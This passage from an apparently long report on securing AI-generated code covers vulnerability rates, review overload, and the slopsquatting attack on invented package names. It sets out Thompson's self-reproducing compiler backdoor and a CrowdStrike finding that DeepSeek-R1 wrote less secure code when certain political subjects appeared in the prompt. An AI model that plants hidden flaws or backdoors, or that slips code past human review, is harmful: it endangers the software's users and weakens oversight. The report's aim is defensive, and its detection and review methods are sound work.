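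## Reviewing AI-generated code

Even a model that passes a thorough audit will sometimes write insecure code, so developers also have to check the code before they merge it. How well they can do that depends on how often the code is flawed and how much of it they have to review.

### How often is generated code insecure?

The best-known figure comes from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws in code. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that models wrote code with a known type of vulnerability in 44% of test tasks, although nearly all the code was free of syntax errors. According to Underhill (2026), in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, the company has tested more than 100 models in four rounds, using standard tasks in several programming languages. Results varied widely by type of flaw:

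| Type of flaw | What it lets an attacker do | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | Read or forge protected data | 87% |
| SQL injection | Slip database commands into an input field | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another visitor's browser through a web page | 15% |
| Log injection | Add false entries to a program's log | 12% |

The 44% failure rate would therefore have been lower if the test had included more database tasks and fewer web-page tasks. It applies only to these security tests and is not the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable. Veracode also profits from concern about insecure code, and its summaries include no score for human programmers on the same tasks. Some of its averages are hard to reconcile, since large models passed 53% of tests and medium and small ones 51%, yet the overall average is 56%. Perhaps the figures cover different sets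 of models.

The lack of progress is more informative, since Veracode's results are comparable from one report to the next. The average pass rate was 55% in its first report. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate this year at 68%, below the 72% that Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives for last year's leader.

Studies of real projects measure how many published files contain a weakness that a scanner can find. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. The paper gives a rate of 12.1% but doesn't make clear whether that covers all the files or only those in Python. A rate below Veracode's is unsurprising, because many files do nothing an attacker could exploit and developers may fix some flaws before publishing.

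*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a detector to identify AI-written changes in the top 1,000 GitHub repositories. AI mostly wrote tests, documentation and code that connects other components, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security settings. The paper also found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects and attributed them to shared models. A scanner rule written for one such passage could therefore find many copies.

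These figures don't show whether people would have done better. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that repository studies do not compare each AI-written file with human code that does the same job. That comparison matters when deciding whether generated code needs special rules, but a reviewer has to find the flaws whether or not people would have made fewer.

### When irrelevant words change the code

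How often a model writes flawed code can also depend on words in the prompt that have nothing to do with the task. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on 50 coding tasks. It added 121 descriptions of whom the code was for to the system prompt, one at a time, and ran each combination of task and description five times. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added description and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

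In a separate test, the researchers asked the model for a complete web app for a Uyghur community. The model built sign-up forms and an administrator's panel, but the app never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Someone testing the app as an ordinary user might not have noticed.

Another model judged whether the code was secure, and it agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sampled answers. Its mistakes could explain the increase only if they were more common for some descriptions than others. Testing 121 descriptions would also produce a few differences by chance, but the significant ones clustered around subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike does not know the cause, but it thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. It suggests that political training may have taught the model that wrote the code to associate these subjects with bad behaviour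 in general.

A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 onto Llama weights often showed an even stronger bias. This hidden flaw appears to have passed from teacher to student, although CrowdStrike did not trace its origin. An integrator should therefore test a coding model with the system prompt and project descriptions it will use, as well as with a public benchmark.

### More code than people can review

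Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

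| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company's total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

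The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that the measure does not capture defects or security incidents. It is especially weak for detecting hidden flaws, because developers reverse a change only after noticing something wrong with it. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the increase in output may be larger than most firms would see.

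An illustration shows how volume and weaker review combine. If N is the number of changes, f the share that are flawed and c the share of flaws that review catches, then

flaws that get through = N × f × (1 − c)

Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, 5% are flawed, and review catches 60% of the flaws. The team then increases its output to 209 changes a week, and its overloaded reviewers catch only 40%. These catch rates are invented because the study did not measure them.

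| Changes a week | Flawed | Share caught | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 60% | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 40% | 3 |
| 209 | about 10 | 60% | about 4 |
| 209 | about 10 | 40% | about 6 |

Code output has doubled, but three times as many flaws get through review. To keep the number of missed flaws at two, reviewers would have to catch 81% of flaws while reading twice as much code.

Adding AI reviewers may not relieve the pressure on human reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft and surveyed 2,590. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. Overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt AI review, which could hide a benefit, but the result does not support the idea that buying a review tool solves the problem. Respondents rated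 other changes as more helpful, including giving reviewers time and support and making authors check their own work before submitting it.

A workable standard has to direct reviewers' time to where it prevents the most harm. It would have four steps: sorting the changes, running automated checks and independent tests, naming a responsible person, and proving the most critical parts correct.

### Sorting changes by possible harm

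The team first lists the parts of its product where a flaw would be serious, such as logins, permissions, payments, encryption, memory handling and anything that processes untrusted input. A change to one of these parts gets a full review, while a correction to a help page gets a light one. Software can apply most of these rules by checking the names of the changed files.

Flaw rates should also influence the list. Veracode's results suggest reviewing code that displays user-supplied text on a web page more closely than an ordinary database query. Tests belong in the higher group because reviewers rely on them to judge other code, even though a mistake in a test does no direct harm.

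The evidence for sorting is indirect. Interviewees in the Microsoft study thought that prioritising their attention would free them for important problems, but none of these studies measured how many flaws sorting prevented. Sorting requires little work beyond drawing up the list and keeping it current. It fails when a harmless-looking change has serious effects elsewhere, as when a function that formats names also supplies text to the login page. Teams can reduce this risk by tracing which parts of the product use the changed code, and by fully reviewing a random sample of low-risk changes.

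### Automated analysis and independent tests

Every change can go through static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. To find cross-site scripting flaws, the tool follows text from where a user enters it to where a page displays it, and reports a problem if nothing makes the text safe on the way. Other automated checks can look for passwords written into the code and for packages that the model invented.

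Scanning takes little effort, but somebody has to investigate the alarms, and a team that sees too many false ones will start ignoring them. Scanners also look for known patterns, and the app for the Uyghur community had no dangerous line for them to flag because its flaw was a missing login check. A test that tried to open the administrator's panel without logging in would have exposed it.

The person or model that writes the tests should work from the requirements, without seeing the code. Otherwise the tests may repeat the code's mistakes. If a model writes code that doesn't guard against the memory overflow described at the start of this report, the tests it writes probably won't check for it either.

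Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how often separately generated programs share mistakes. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the same T tests, and their failures are unrelated, the expected number of shared failures is

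E = F₁ × F₂ / T

In tests, AI-written programs shared far more failures than they would if they failed independently, even when different models wrote them. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail 10 out of 100 tests would have about one failure in common.

The researchers then combined five programs and took the majority answer. Average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs' failures had been unrelated. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. It is therefore better to have a different model write the tests than the one that wrote the code, but its tests will still miss some of the same mistakes.

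People also share blind spots. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programs that people wrote independently often failed on the same inputs. Independent tests also take longer to write and depend on clear requirements. If the requirements omit who may open the administrator's panel, two careful test writers could both leave out a test for that restriction.

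### Naming a responsible person

Once the automated checks pass, a named person decides whether to merge the change and is responsible for that decision. For a high-risk change, this person should be able to explain how the code handles hostile input and which tests support that explanation.

The best evidence for careful human review comes from *AI Code in the Wild*, which found that AI-introduced defects lasted longer and spread to more files and repositories when review was shallow. This is a correlation, and projects with shallow review may be worse run in other ways.

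Human review also takes more time than any other step. The median respondent in the Microsoft survey already spent six to ten hours a week on it. Under pressure, reviewers can end up approving code they haven't read, as the growth in approvals without comment suggests. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research by Ji and colleagues in which developers rated AI-generated code as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary.

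People can still review AI-generated code, even though nobody can read all of it as fast as a model writes it. A team can slow the flow of changes, and the responsible person need not do all the checking. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, wants every change to come with evidence such as test results, so that the reviewer can concentrate on risk and intent. Monperrus, a software researcher, concludes instead that people must not be the ones who check AI's output, because a model can write in seconds what takes a competent developer a day.

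Bloomberg has tried limiting how many AI-generated changes its reviewers receive. *Pomona* (2026) describes an AI agent there that proposes small improvements to existing code, with a target of one a day and mandatory human review. The agent made 39 proposals in 55 working days, and the team accepted 32, including 25 without comment. Those 25 may have been simple enough to need no comment, but the figures don't show whether reviewers checked them carefully. A team could find out by occasionally adding a known flaw to a test copy of a change and recording how often reviewers catch it.

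### Proving small critical parts correct

Tests check a program on a limited number of inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets a precise specification for every input the specification covers. Software called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

The memory overflow described earlier shows the difference. If a program stores sizes as 32-bit numbers, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295, a request for 1,073,741,825 items of four bytes each wraps round to just four bytes. Ordinary tests would never use such a long list. For n items of s bytes each, the missing check is

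n ≤ M / s

where M is the largest number the program can store, s is greater than zero, and the division rounds down. A proof would show that, for every possible n and s, the function either refuses the request or allocates at least n × s bytes.

Even this specification is incomplete, because a function that refused every request would satisfy it. The specification must also say when the function has to succeed. Formal proof of generated code fails mainly in this way, when the proof is correct but the specification omits something important. If a model writes both the code and the specification, it may leave the same case out of each. A person should therefore write or closely review the specification, which is often shorter than the code. Flaws can also survive in anything the proof assumes to be correct, such as the compiler or the processor.

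The labor involved has traditionally limited formal proof to small programs. When researchers verified seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, in 2009, the proof took roughly 20 person-years. Models that can write proofs should reduce that labor, but someone still has to decide what to prove. Proof is better suited to small, stable parts that many other programs depend on, such as a memory allocator or the code that checks permissions, than to a web page whose requirements change every week.

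### Using a second model as reviewer

Many teams already ask one model to review another's code. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested how many bugs such reviewers catch. The researchers traced 174 real bugs from 11 open-source Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then had AI reviewers examine those pull requests. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own reviews, found about a third of the bugs and nearly half of the most severe ones.

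Newer models may do better, but the researchers included only bugs that another model had judged visible in the code, and few were security flaws. Adding a model that catches 33% of flaws to the overloaded team in the earlier example would reduce the number getting through from about six to about four, provided the model's misses were unrelated to the human reviewers'.

The usefulness of an AI reviewer's comments is a poor guide to how many bugs it finds. AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI reviewers assist people rather than decide whether to merge code. An integrator can test a tool on its own past bugs before relying on it.

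A reviewer's false alarms waste time, and a reviewer that rewrites code can also break a working program. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems, then review their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer could change the program but not run it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
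|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review by a different model helped only when the reviewer was better at these problems than the model that wrote the code. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's work raised the time per problem from 39 to 112 seconds and the cost from $0.19 to $0.44, which is small compared with the cost of a developer's time. Teams can avoid most of the damage by having the reviewer suggest changes and then running the tests before accepting any.

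*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 documents and pieces of code containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%, but that was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The benefit may therefore have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a different model. The study was small, and Song could not verify some records for the same-model reviews.

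Using another company's model to review code only partly reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models, even from different companies. When the two best models available are both wrong, they may therefore be more likely to make the same mistake than two weaker models.

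A human reviewer may add more independence than a third model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. Nobody has shown that the same gap exists in code review, which is very different from forecasting.

Teams that use several AI reviewers also need a rule for disagreements. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If code review follows the same pattern, a majority vote could discard the one correct warning. For high-risk changes, investigating every plausible warning, even from a single reviewer, is safer but means accepting more false alarms.

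The reviewing model should, where possible, have a different lineage from the model that wrote the code, provided it is capable enough. Average error rates understate the need for this, because a shared hidden flaw could make both models fail at once. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and the model distilled from it both wrote less secure code when given the same political words, so either would be a poor choice to review the other's code. Models with different product names can also share a lineage. Composer 2 is partly built on Kimi 2.5, so it would be a poor choice to review Kimi 2.5's code. The lineage records and tests described earlier can reveal such a connection.

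### Existing standards and special rules

Published guidance differs on how much AI-generated code people need to read. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from the software-security non-profit OWASP and the Debian operating-system project require human review of every pull request. By contrast, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

In version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework, published in 2022, the US standards agency NIST asks developers to review or analyse their code and test the running program, but lets them choose the methods. NIST's 2024 profile for AI adds practices for building models. The profile treats human-written and AI-generated code alike, because NIST assumes that developers should check all code before using it.

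The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a guide in 2025 with security instructions that developers can give to coding assistants. Such instructions take almost no effort to use, but they can't replace checking the generated code, because they may have no effect, as *Broken by Default* found.

Requiring a human to approve every change is easy to audit, but approval is weak evidence of how closely anyone read the code. NIST's approach adapts better to different risks, though a firm could satisfy it with weak methods. Neither approach covers what a team should do when the volume of code doubles. A firm using either could limit how many changes each reviewer handles and delay merging when the queue exceeds what reviewers can handle within that limit.

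The case for special rules for generated code rests on its volume, people's misplaced trust in it and the repetition of flaws. One model can put the same flaw into thousands of projects, far more than a careless programmer would affect. The person submitting the code may also never have understood it, so reviewers can no longer rely on that understanding as a check.

Special rules for AI-generated code are hard to apply, however. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried an "AI" label by the end of the study, so a stricter rule for generated code would have applied to nearly all of them. Developers can also avoid the rule by leaving off the label, and it is unclear which rule should cover a function that a model drafted and a person rewrote. Human-written code that handles payments needs careful review too.

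It is therefore better to review all code under one standard based on the harm it could cause, with a few additions for generated code. The developer should record which model wrote the code, so that others can find it if that model proves flawed. Any AI reviewer should come from a different model lineage than the one that wrote the code, and a person who did not write the prompt should approve high-risk changes. If the developer forgets to record the model, the code still gets the review its risk requires.

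## Tracing generated code through commits, packages and builds

Once a team has merged generated code, it looks like any other code. If somebody later discovers that one version of a model regularly left out a security check, the team can find the affected code only if it recorded which code that version wrote. The record has to cover every step from the developer accepting the code to the finished program reaching a customer.

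### Labels in the commit history

Developers save each change to a project as a commit, with a message that stays in the project's history. A label in that message should name the tool, the exact model version and the person responsible for the change. The exact version matters because a flaw may affect only one version of one model. Recording what the model did also helps, and if the tool adds the label automatically, developers don't have to remember to do it. In the discussion that followed Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, the developer Konstantin Ryabitsev said he had easily got his coding agent to note whether it had helped with design, code or tests.

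For most of 2026, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had to label AI-assisted contributions. The label was originally an "Assisted-by" line with the tool and model version. In July, Christian Brauner proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave proprietary companies free advertising and added little useful information. The project adopted the short form, but senior maintainers agreed in October to drop the line altogether, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026).

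By early November, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer included the line. A person must still review all AI-generated code, take full responsibility for it and add their own "Signed-off-by" tag; AI agents may not add this tag. The documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also asks contributors to disclose their tools, their prompts and the parts of the work affected. They can do this in the commit message or in a cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes. Cover letters usually stay in the mailing-list archive, so anyone tracing a flaw years later may have to search there too.

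Few contributors used the label while the rule was in force. LWN, a Linux development news site, counted 31 labelled commits in version 7.0. Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, found 706 in the first test release of version 7.2, or about 5%. For version 7.3, LWN counted 1,884 among 18,533 commits, or about 10%. Nobody knows how many commits should have had a label. One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors use language models, but they may not use them for every change. If models helped with half the changes in version 7.3, only about one in five of those had a label.

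Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. At least one maintainer removed the labels before accepting changes. A developer on the Linux kernel mailing list pointed out that a contributor can deny using a model and nobody can prove otherwise. Laurent Pinchart still wanted some form of required disclosure, because a rule sets expectations even if some people break it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thought the choice of tool was irrelevant: "I expect people to understand what they are doing."

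Torvalds's argument is reasonable for review, but it doesn't help with tracing, because a developer can understand a function and still miss its hidden flaw. Even incomplete labels would help people find some of a faulty model's code, though a missing label wouldn't prove that the code came from somewhere else. The kernel project had already stopped recording the model version, the most useful part of the label for tracing.

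Even a good label can get lost, because developers often combine several commits into one and rewrite the message, or copy a function into another project without its history. Software that adds labels should therefore also check that they are still there after a merge.

### Projects that ban generated code

Gentoo, a Linux distribution, has banned AI-assisted contributions since April 2024, citing copyright, ethical and quality concerns. The operating system NetBSD presumes that generated code is "tainted", meaning its licensing is in doubt, and requires written approval from the project's core team before anyone commits it. That rule was still in force in October 2026, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT, which also reports that System76 bans AI content in its COSMIC desktop. Debian's developers debated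 AI-generated contributions early in 2026 but reached no decision, according to Brockmeier's *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions* (2026).

Gentoo's ban covers work on Gentoo itself but not the thousands of outside programs it packages, so users would still have generated code on their computers even if every contributor complied. A ban also gives anyone who breaks it a reason to hide that they used a model, so the project has no record of which one.

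### Detecting unlabelled code

Detectors look for statistical differences between human and generated code. In *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (2025), Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues found that existing tools performed poorly and generalised badly. Their own best classifier scored 82.55 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. For *Droid* (2025), Orel, Paul and colleagues assembled more than a million samples in seven programming languages, with output from 43 models. Detectors trained on narrower collections did badly on unfamiliar languages and kinds of program. Most also failed to detect code from models prompted to write more like a person, although training a detector on a few such samples largely fixed that.

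Model developers could watermark generated code by building a statistical pattern into the model's choice of tokens. *Is Watermarking LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh and colleagues, 2024) found that renaming variables or inserting unused code can erase the watermark. Programmers make changes like these during ordinary editing, so they may remove a watermark unintentionally.

Detection is a weak basis for enforcing a ban because many accusations could be false, as with lineage tests. If 100 of 1,000 submissions break the ban, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 90 generated submissions and 45 human ones. Detectors are more useful for surveys such as *AI Code in the Wild*, because researchers estimating the overall share of generated code can correct for known error rates. But knowing that a model probably wrote a function doesn't reveal which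 model or version it was.

### Packages that don't exist

Much of a modern program consists of packages, ready-made components that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker can collect these invented names by asking a model ordinary coding questions, then publish malware under one of them. A developer who follows the model's advice to use that package then installs the malware.

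In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from the installation commands in the output and by asking the models which packages the code or task needed. They then checked whether the names appeared in the registries' own lists.

Of 2.23 million package names generated by AI models, 19.7% did not exist, including 205,474 distinct names. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. These are lower bounds, because an invented name would count as real if somebody had already registered it.

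An attacker needs invented package names that recur, and many do. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

A 2024 test showed that people do install such packages. Bar Lanyado, then at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called "huggingface-cli" and published an empty one under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, though some may have come from automated systems. Installation instructions in an Alibaba repository included it.

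The models in the Spracklen study are now old. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) found that models with higher scores on a coding benchmark tended to invent fewer packages, so current models probably do better on ordinary requests. But the wording of the prompt still matters. *Library Hallucinations in LLMs* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a one-letter mistake in a library's name led models to use a nonexistent library in up to 26% of tasks. When the prompt named a fake library, models used it in up to 99% of tasks. These figures are worst cases, and neither paper covers models released in 2026.

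Checking only that a package exists catches a name until an attacker registers it, and then the check passes. A team can protect itself better with four rules:

1. Developers and coding agents may install packages only from an approved list or an internal copy of the registry.
2. A person approves each addition after looking at its publisher, age, source code and users. A new package with a plausible name and no history needs a good explanation.
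3. The installer refuses anything published in the past few days, which gives security companies time to find malware.
4. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every approved package, and the build stops if a download doesn't match.

The approved list provides most of the protection, because an invented name won't be on it unless somebody approves it by mistake. The lock file can't correct a bad approval, since it would simply record the attacker's package. The main drawback is delay, especially for agents that would otherwise install any package. A team that lets agents experiment freely should isolate them from passwords and production systems, because some packages run code during installation.

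### What the SBOM shows

Once a team has chosen its packages, the SBOM carries that information to customers. The minimum elements that CISA and its partners published on 29 July 2026 replace a US list from 2021. They contain 17 data fields, of which ten are new:

| About the SBOM | About each component |
|---|---|
| Author and signature | Name, version and producer |
| Format name and version | Identifiers |
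| Tool name and version | Licence |
| SBOM version and timestamp | Hash value and algorithm |
| Generation context | Relationship to other components |

None of these fields shows whether a model wrote a component, though two could be misread as doing so. "Tool name" means the software that produced the SBOM, and "generation context" means the stage at which it did so, such as before or after the build. The producer field names an organisation even if a model wrote the code.

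The 2021 list called only for top-level components, while the new one calls for every component, including packages that other packages need, at any depth. This would help a company find a malicious package several layers down. But a function that a model writes directly into a company's own file is not a separate component, so it doesn't get an entry. If the model has reproduced a flawed function from a public library, searching the SBOM for that library will find nothing.

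An SBOM's component identifiers may include the hash of a particular commit, which links the SBOM to the project's history. If the supplier has labelled its commits, an investigator can follow that link and look for the faulty model there. For closed software, the supplier would have to do the search. Suppliers could also add the model's name and version to the SBOM as a custom property, though customers couldn't search for it reliably until suppliers agreed on a common format. The minimum elements are guidance and, as CISA notes, create no new requirements.

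### Thompson's compiler

A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a program that a computer can run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could pass on a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source code:

1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it inserts a secret password that opens any account.
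2. Make a second change, so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. Compile this altered source and install the resulting program as the official compiler.
4. Delete both changes from the source.

Anyone who reads the source now finds nothing wrong. But they have to compile it with the installed compiler, which recognises what it is compiling and puts both changes back. Every compiler built this way inherits the flaw, and so does every login program it compiles, even when the source is clean.

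### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect this attack, first in a 2005 paper and then in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The method uses a second, unrelated compiler, T, to check the suspect compiler, A, whose source code is S.

1. Compile S with A. The result should match A exactly. If it doesn't, find out why before going further, since the build may depend on something like the date.
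2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. B will differ from A byte for byte, because T translates code differently, but it should behave as S specifies.
3. Compile S with B to get another compiler, C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A has not been tampered with, both A and B do what S specifies, so they should produce identical output from the same source, and C should match A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, T would not have inserted it into B, so C lacks the backdoor and differs from A.

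T can have flaws as long as it has no backdoor that would affect this test, so a small compiler from an unrelated group is a good choice even if it is slow. Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor, which the test exposed. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as an ordinary bug, so somebody has to investigate it. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, which somebody still has to check for flaws.

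### Reproducible builds

The comparison works only if a compiler produces the same output every time. Reproducible builds extend this requirement to all software. Anyone with the same source, tools and instructions should get an identical file, so several parties can build a program independently and compare hashes. This would expose an attack like the one on SolarWinds in 2020, in which intruders inserted a backdoor while the company was building its software and left the stored source code clean.

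In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale? Yes.* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt 709,816 packages from historical versions of the Nix software collection. Between 69% and 91% were identical to the originals, depending on the version, and the rate generally rose over time. About 15% of the failures occurred because the files contained the build date, which developers can fix by using a constant date instead.

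Reproducible builds alone would not catch Thompson's backdoor. If everyone used the same corrupted compiler, they would all produce the same corrupted file, and the hashes would match. Reproducible builds also do not catch insecure code that a model wrote, because that code is in the source and every uncorrupted build will include it.

### Why models have no exact equivalent

Developers can rarely reproduce a training run bit for bit. Computers round numbers during training, so the order of addition affects the result. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs or types of chip. The small differences this causes accumulate over thousands of training steps.

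In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reproduced training exactly on different types of graphics chip by using extra precision and recording some rounding decisions. Their largest model was only GPT-2, and the method requires extra computing and storage.

Even if training could be repeated exactly, a model's weights would have no readable source. A compiler's source states what the compiler should do, so confirming that the compiler matches its source is informative. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training data and code, which don't state how it will behave. In the owl experiment, repeating the training exactly would produce the same student with the same preference, and a reader would still see only numbers.

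Wheeler's use of an unrelated compiler doesn't carry over either. An auditor could train one student on data from the suspect teacher and another on data from an unrelated teacher, then look for suspicious differences in their answers. But the students would differ even if both teachers were harmless, so a mismatch alone wouldn't show that the suspect teacher was flawed.

### Generated code as training data

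Labels could also let developers exclude generated code from the training data of new models or down-weight it, meaning that each labelled example has less influence on training. The benefit depends on how much of the generated code has labels. If g is the share of all code that models wrote, l is the share that carries a correct label, and w is the weight given to labelled code, the share of training influence that comes from generated code is

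s = (g − l + w × l) / (1 − l + w × l)

The table assumes that models wrote half the code in a dataset.

| Generated code with a label | Influence if developers exclude labelled code | Influence at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 47% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% |
| 100% | 0% | 33% |

If generated code were labelled about as often as it is in the Linux kernel, excluding labelled code from training data would barely change the proportion of generated code. It could even lower the quality of the remaining code, if contributors who label their code also check it more carefully. A detector could find more of the unlabelled generated code, and a model developer with plenty of data could accept losing some human-written code to false positives.

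Using the labels also takes extra work, because they are in commit messages and training sets usually contain source files without their commit history. A single file may mix human and generated lines, so the developer would have to trace each passage back to the commit that introduced it.

Excluding all generated code may not be necessary. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models deteriorated over successive generations when generated data replaced the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that keeping the original data and adding generated data to it avoided this. Neither result shows whether a particular security flaw would persist through repeated training on generated code, because a model's average performance can hold up while it keeps making one specific mistake.

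Developers should filter out code with insecure habits that a scanner can recognise, whoever wrote it, as Xia and Alalfi did. Labels matter more for flaws that scanners miss. If a version of a coding model turns out to have a backdoor, the developer of the next model could remove the code that version wrote and keep the rest, but only if the labels name the version.

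## Responding when a flaw is found upstream

A hidden flaw in a base model, dataset or coding tool often comes to light only after other developers have built on it. The original developer can correct its own copy, but everyone downstream has to hear about the flaw and deal with it separately. A full response has six steps:

1. Confirm the flaw. Someone other than the finder repeats the test on the exact file, identified by its hash, and on a similar model that should be clean.
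2. Find the derivatives. Developers and integrators search their AI-BOMs, SBOMs and commit labels for the affected version, and run lineage tests on models whose origin is in doubt.
3. Warn the owners. The warning should name the affected version and explain what the flaw does, how to test for it and what to do in the meantime.
4. Limit use. An integrator can switch to another model, or cut off the flawed one's access to tools, passwords and customer data.
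5. Repair the model or withdraw it.
6. Test again, with the original test, variations on it and ordinary capability tests. Repeat this after any later fine-tuning or compression.

Replacing a flawed coding tool protects only future code, so the integrator also has to find and fix the code the old version generated. The publisher of a flawed dataset has to reach everyone who has trained a model on it or holds a copy.

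An integrator may have to act before anyone knows what caused a flaw. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause when it studied its models' behaviour in cybersecurity incidents in 2026. Its pre-release audits had not revealed how serious the problem was, so it added tests for those behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

Integrators need to know a backdoor's trigger so that they can block it and search their logs for it, but publishing it would also reveal it to attackers. The developer can send the trigger privately to the integrators it knows and publish a notice without it. Integrators who see only the public notice can stop using the model, but they can't check whether anyone has already attacked them.

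### Why recall is hard

A developer that offers a model only as an online service can replace it for every customer at once. Downloaded weights keep working on other people's computers whatever the developer does, and the developer may not know who has them.

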